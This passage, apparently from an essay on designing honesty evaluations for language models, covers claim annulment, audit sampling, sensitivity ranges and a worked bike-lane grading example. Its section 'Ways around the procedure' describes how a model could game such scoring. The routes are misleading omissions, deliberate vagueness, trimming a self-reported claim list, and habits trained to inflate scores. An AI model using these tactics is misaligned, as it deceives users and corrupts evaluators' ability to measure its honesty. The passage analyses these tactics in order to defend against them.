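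MLPerf's rules show that competing companies will accept this kind of review, but not how many errors it catches. Disputes about what a sentence implies will be harder to settle than disputes about code. MLPerf keeps its committee's deliberations confidential, but an honesty evaluation should publish its own because readers need to know which interpretations were contested. The process adds about three weeks.

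Some claims will still have no fair verdict. The published rules should specify when to annul a claim, for example when no source addresses it or when equally good sources conflict. Whoever applies the rule should not see the model's name or its score so far. When Masimov and colleagues reviewed 606 claims that a model had rejected as contradicting medical guidelines, they found 50 that reflected another source and 37 that reflected a different version of the guidelines. A grader could reasonably count these as errors, accept them or annul them.

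The evaluator should report the share of each model's claims that were annulled, and the score the model would get if those claims counted as unsupported. Without those figures, a grader could improve a score by finding more reasons to annul. Models annul too rarely when they resolve forecasting questions, so people should also check some of the claims that were not annulled.

### Auditing a sample and reporting a range

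Masimov and colleagues also found that only 44.7 to 50.6 percent of the claims the model rejected were real errors, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found few mistakes, and the researchers estimate that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong.

Suppose a checker with similar error rates accepts 900 claims and rejects 100. About 50 of the rejected claims and 29 of the accepted ones would be wrong, so the answers would contain 79 errors instead of the 100 the checker counted. An audit that covers only rejected claims would miss more than a third of those errors, so the sample has to include both kinds of claims.

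A random sample of 100 claims estimates a checker's error rate to within about 10 percentage points at worst, and 400 claims to within 5. Baumann and colleagues found that even 100 human labels protected better against false positives than 100,000 model labels.

The last step is to show how much the score depends on the rules. Multiverse analysis does this by running every defensible setting and reporting all the results. Yorke (2026) did something close to this for a model judge in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. GPT-4.1 compared the same two sets of answers to 500 prompts, one from each of two models, under eight sets of instructions that varied the criteria, verdict format and task description. One model's score ranged from 49.4 to 53.9, where 50 is a tie, so which model came out ahead depended on the instructions.

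Individual verdicts were much less stable than the total. When Yorke reran the default instructions unchanged, the outcome changed on 21.2 percent of prompts, but most of the changes cancelled out and the score moved by about one point. Yorke therefore recommends choosing the alternatives in advance, repeating each one, and reporting changes in individual verdicts as well as in the score. The two models were nearly level to begin with, which makes such changes more likely. The judge was also choosing the better answer, not grading honesty.

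This took 17 runs and 17,000 requests to the judge. Many honesty settings would take less work to vary, because a new hedge table or penalty requires only another calculation from the same claim record.

An evaluator comparing models should report the gap between them under each setting as well as each model's range. Suppose one model scores between 60 and 72 across the settings and another between 55 and 67. The ranges overlap, but the first model could still be five points ahead under every setting.

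### Grading the bike-lane reply

Suppose the evaluator has published these rules. Claims mean what a typical reader would take them to mean, and implied claims count. "Probably" is worth 0.75 and covers only its own sentence, while unhedged claims are worth 0.95. "About" allows a difference of five percentage points. Police records take priority over a council's account of its own project, and a claim that no suitable source can settle is annulled. The claim record then looks like this:

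| Claim | Stated or implied | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lanes made cycling safer. | Stated | 0.75 | False |
| The council's report puts the fall in injuries at about 30 percent. | Stated | 0.95 | True |
| Injuries fell by about 30 percent. | Implied | 0.95 | False |
| Most residents support the lanes. | Stated | 0.95 | Annulled |
| Bike lanes made cycling safer in similar towns. | Stated | 0.95 | Annulled |

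The evaluator rejects the claim about residents because only volunteers answered the survey, and the claim about similar towns because the injury figures don't show what caused the changes. The developer may object that the reply never adopted the council's figure as its own. The committee could settle this by showing the reply to a few dozen people and asking how far they think injuries fell. This would be too expensive to do for every claim, but affordable for the disputed ones.

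If the preregistered alternatives are to ignore implied claims and to count annulled claims as unsupported, factual precision comes out as follows:

| | Annulled claims left out | Annulled claims count as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Implied claims count | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Only stated claims count | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The evaluator would report a precision of 0.33, a range of 0.20 to 0.50, and an annulment rate of 40 percent. The Brier score, which leaves out annulled claims, is 0.49 with the implied claim and 0.28 without it. For the same reply, the lenient grader had given a precision of 1 and a Brier score of 0, while the strict grader had given a precision of 0 and a Brier score of 0.89.

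Part of this improvement comes from deciding which settings are defensible. If the list had included skipping hedged sentences as opinion, the top of the range would have gone back up to 1, because the statement about the council's report would have been the only claim left. Excluding that setting is reasonable because "Probably, yes" is the reply's answer to the question. A developer who disagrees can object, but only before the test, without knowing how this reply will turn out.

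Whether the reply was honest about injuries still depends on whether the implied claim counts as an assertion. The fixed proposition gives the simplest result, since the reply committed to yes and the correct answer was no.

### Ways around the procedure

A model could still mislead people with true statements. Counting implied claims catches the council's figure, but none of the nine steps solves the problem of omissions. Suppose the system had written only "The council reports that injuries fell by 27 percent", although it knew about the controlled study. The sentence is true, and no particular words in it suggest that such a study doesn't exist. The evaluator could ask readers whether they now think the lanes work and compare their answers with the evidence. That would expose some misleading omissions, but readers' own opinions also affect their answers, and no model response can include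 everything relevant.

Vague writing is easier to handle. The grader annuls only the unclear claim and keeps the rest of the sentence, whereas Claimify would drop the whole sentence. A model that writes vaguely also gets a high annulment rate and a score range with a low minimum. This approach works only if readers look beyond the main score, and it is unfair to a model that makes a true claim nobody has documented.

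The grader could avoid guesswork by asking the model to list its own claims and its confidence in each. But the model would then choose what it gets graded on, and the bike-lane system could leave out the injury figure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the closest thing anyone has tried, an early test of training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) later explained the reasoning, comparing a confession to an anonymous tip line in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. The model earns a reward for honesty in the confession and keeps whatever it earned for the original answer, even if it admits a fault. They hypothesize that this will produce honest confessions.

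In a published evaluation, each false claim on the model's list of intended claims would lower its score, so a developer would have a reason to train the model to make short, safe lists. The list should therefore only add claims to the record. If it contains a claim that the extractor missed, the grader can include it, but the list can't remove a claim that readers would find in the model's answer.

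Developers can also train models to score well under public rules. Private questions, such as the 500 that Scale Labs uses for its MASK leaderboard, stop a model from memorising answers but not from learning habits that raise its score. It might attribute every figure to a source, for example, so that fewer claims count as its own. Such training does no harm when a rule matches what users need, since a model trained to use "probably" for things that are true 75 percent of the time has become more useful. When a rule doesn't match what users need, evaluators have to notice the new habit in fresh answers and change the rules for the next round. The change will always come a round late, and scores from different rounds will not be comparable.

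A human audit of 100 claims would take about 22 hours at the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues' expert needed. The challenge period would cause a longer delay, and a developer may not want to hold back a release for it. The evaluator could publish a provisional score first and a final one a month later, although most people will have read the provisional one by then.
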